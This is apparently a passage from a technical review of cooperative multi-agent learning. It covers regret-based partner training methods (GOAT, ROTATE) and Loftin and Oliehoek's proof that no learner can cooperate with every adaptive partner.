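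GOAT's estimate of regret could work poorly in Space Invaders because it treats the partner's score with a copy of itself as the best possible score. S2-distant earns 1,141 points with a copy of itself, 1,548 with H(S2) and 2,375 with its own helper. GOAT would calculate a regret of −407 for H(S2), while comparison with S2-distant's own helper gives 827. Every partner scored higher with every Atari helper than with a copy of itself, so all the estimates would be negative. The adversary could still look for the least negative one. For H(S2), it would find S2-close, which was one of the two partners that H(S2) helped least.

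*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out that even exact regret leaves a loophole. It describes a robot chef that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. The best partner keeps its distance and earns a high score, while a helper that comes too close earns nothing more. That helper's regret is high, but once the robot has stopped, no partner could do any better. ROTATE therefore also measures regret from mid-game situations and rewards partners that can still cooperate with someone from that point.

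ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in five of six tasks. The exception was a kitchen whose two halves each contain everything a cook needs, where training against a partner that simply minimised the score worked best. Where players could score only by coordinating, that training did worse than every other method. Each ship in Space Invaders can also score alone, but a hostile partner can end the game for both. Wang and colleagues also tested the methods only with competent partners.

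### Why no helper can learn to cooperate with everyone

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no helper, however it is trained, can eventually learn to work with every willing partner if partners can adapt in arbitrary ways.

They consider a learner and a partner who repeat a simple game forever. In each round, each chooses one of N actions, and the learner receives a payoff between 0 and 1. The learner knows the payoffs but not the partner's strategy, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner's regret is the long-run average payoff it could have earned by following the best of a given set of strategies from the start, minus the average it actually earns. The first average accounts for how the partner would have reacted to that strategy.

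Some partners make the task hopeless because the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose one partner cooperates only as long as the learner always chooses left, and another only as long as it always chooses right. A single wrong choice permanently lowers the payoff from 2 to 1. The learner's first move must be wrong for one of them, so the best average payoff it can guarantee with both is 1.5, by choosing its side with a coin toss at the start.

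Loftin and Oliehoek rule out grudges by assuming that the partner is "open-ended". This means that each strategy in the set has a fixed long-run average payoff, which the learner will get if it commits to that strategy from now on, whatever it did before. Even then, for every N of at least 3, there is a game in which any learner meets some open-ended partner with whom

regret ≥ ½ × ((N − 2) / N − δ)²

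where δ can be any positive number smaller than (N − 2) / N. With ten actions and a very small δ, the learner loses at least about 0.32 per round out of a possible 1. As N grows, this bound approaches one half.

The proof uses a game in which the learner gets a reward of 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. At first the partner chooses at random among the N actions, so the learner averages 1/N and learns nothing about which action will be rewarded later.

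Suppose the learner is certain to settle on one action eventually. The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then rewards a single action by repeating it whenever the learner chose it in the previous round. The partner's designer picks the action the learner was least likely to settle on. The learner therefore usually keeps earning 1/N, although it could have earned nearly 1.

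A learner that never stops exploring has the opposite problem. The partner's designer, who knows the learning algorithm, can work out how long the learner is likely to try each action before switching. The partner chooses at random for slightly longer than that, and would only then start to match the learner. Every action would earn a reward of 1 in the long run, but the learner almost never repeats one long enough to find this out.

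Other learners settle with some probability and otherwise explore forever. Raising that probability makes a learner lose more to the first kind of partner and less to the second. The theorem's bound comes from the point where the two losses are equal.

This result covers the worst case, in which the partner's designer knows the learner's algorithm in full. No ordinary person would play like this partner. For learners that might either settle or explore forever, the partner's strategy may not even be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

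Learning is possible under a stronger assumption, that the partner always settles into a steady response within a bounded time, but this excludes some natural partners. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule unrelated to Fictitious Co-Play, a player responds to how often the other has chosen each action. If the learner has chosen left for 1,000 rounds, it may have to choose right more than 1,000 times before such a partner changes its response, and this delay grows the longer they have played.

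Loftin and Oliehoek propose assuming instead that the partner adapts for good reasons. In one version, the partner chooses the simplest of the strategies that it expects to earn the most, given its beliefs about the learner. A partner who is sure that the learner will always go left would have no reason to plan to hold a grudge if it goes right. In the other version, the partner can reason only to a limited depth. The simplest players don't adapt at all, the next level adapts to them, and so on up to a fixed level. They do not yet have an algorithm that is guaranteed to succeed under either assumption.

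The theorem does not apply to a helper paired with a frozen partner, such as H(S2) with S2, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt from game to game. It matters more for people, who do adapt. A developer can't promise that a helper will learn to work with every willing person, only with people who adapt in certain ways. Neither proposal covers saboteurs, because both assume that the partner shares the learner's goal.
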